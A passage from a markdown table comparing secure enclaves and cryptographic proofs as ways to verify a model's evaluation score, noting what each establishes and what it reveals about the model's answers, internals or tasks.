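| Secure enclave | a score tied to one model and one set of tasks | the same, unless it can also inspect the tasks | the score, but nothing about the model's internals |
| Cryptographic proof | a score that anyone can check without trusting a chip | the same, unless it can also inspect the tasks | the model's answers, but not its internals; the developer sees the tasks |
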